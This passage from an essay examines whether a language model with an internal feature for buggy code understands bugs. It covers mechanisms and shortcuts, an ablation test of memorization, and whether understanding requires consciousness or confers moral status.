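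A fair comparison would give programmers and models the same rewritten programs. Misleading names probably slow people down too, and a weakness that experts share shouldn't count as evidence that a model lacks understanding. If the programmers recovered after tracing the values and the model didn't, they would differ in what they can do when a familiar pattern fails.

### Which system does the understanding

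Chen and colleagues recommend stating which system is supposed to understand what. They distinguish a trained model with fixed weights, an embedded system that can also use tools or instructions while it works, and a distributed system that can include several models or people. For bugs, these could be a model that reads a function, an agent that can also run it, and an agent together with the programmer who reviews its repairs. The agent may be able to predict a failure that the model alone would miss, because Python carries out some of the computation. The agent and programmer together may understand a fault better than either does alone when only the programmer knows what the software is for.

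A single feature is a smaller unit than any of these, and it does not understand bugs by itself. It could be an essential part of a model that does, but the connections that Beckmann and Queloz require run through many features and the weights between them. A claim about understanding also needs to specify the kind of bug, because a model may understand why a loop skips an item but not why two parts of a program sometimes overwrite each other's data.

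A model may use several mechanisms at once, even for one kind of fault. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is near 92 while another computes that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. Wu and colleagues' small transformer likewise kept its early shortcuts after it had learned to follow variables.

A shortcut can also override a sound mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on models that contain a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument with the absurd premise that all vegetations are institutions, because mechanisms that respond to content overrode the circuit. A model could similarly contain a working circuit for checking loop bounds and still approve a faulty loop because the rest of the code looks professional.

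Such a mistake wouldn't prove that the model lacks understanding, since programmers who understand bugs also make careless mistakes. But it makes understanding harder to infer from success, because a correct answer may come from the circuit, the shortcut or both, and the mix may change from one program to the next. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even genuine understanding in a language model can't justify trusting it the way people trust minds that rely on fewer, more general principles.

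Removing some parts of a model's weights could help distinguish bug detection that relies on memorization from detection that relies on a general mechanism. In one experiment, researchers removed the parts that matter for only a few inputs and kept those that matter across many. The model then recited less of its training text and did worse on factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact. The same procedure should reduce a model's detection of famous bugs if it has memorized them, and mostly preserve its detection of new bugs if that depends on a general mechanism.

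### Understanding and conscious experience

Some philosophers think that understanding requires conscious experience as well as connections and abilities. David Bourget holds that to grasp something is to have an experience of a certain kind. Searle held that a state can be about something in its own right only if it could in principle become conscious. Chen and colleagues report that earlier discussions tended to dismiss a link between understanding and consciousness, while some recent authors consider the ability to imagine things essential to understanding. Someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn seems to add something. The comparison may deepen the same understanding, or provide another kind that a being without experience couldn't have.

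The philosopher Henk de Regt argues against one version of this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Programmers have good reason to agree, since someone can be certain that she has found a bug and then see the test fail again, or fix a routine bug correctly without any sense of insight. But de Regt's argument is only about the "aha" feeling. Some understanding may still depend on imagining how a thing works, as the bowling ball and the peppercorn suggest.

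A feature that represents bugs can't settle whether a model has experiences, regardless of whether understanding requires consciousness. If it does, we would need separate evidence of consciousness before concluding from the feature that the model understands bugs. If it doesn't, the model could understand bugs without experiencing anything, so its understanding wouldn't be evidence of experience.

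The feature also doesn't establish that the model has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. On many views, moral status depends on the ability to suffer or enjoy things. A system can represent a fault in a program without finding it unpleasant. Python, for example, detects undefined names, and no one supposes that it suffers as a result. Other views base moral status on having goals or preferences of one's own. Finding evidence of those would require studying what the model pursues and avoids across many situations, and a feature for faulty code would be a small and uncertain part of that evidence.
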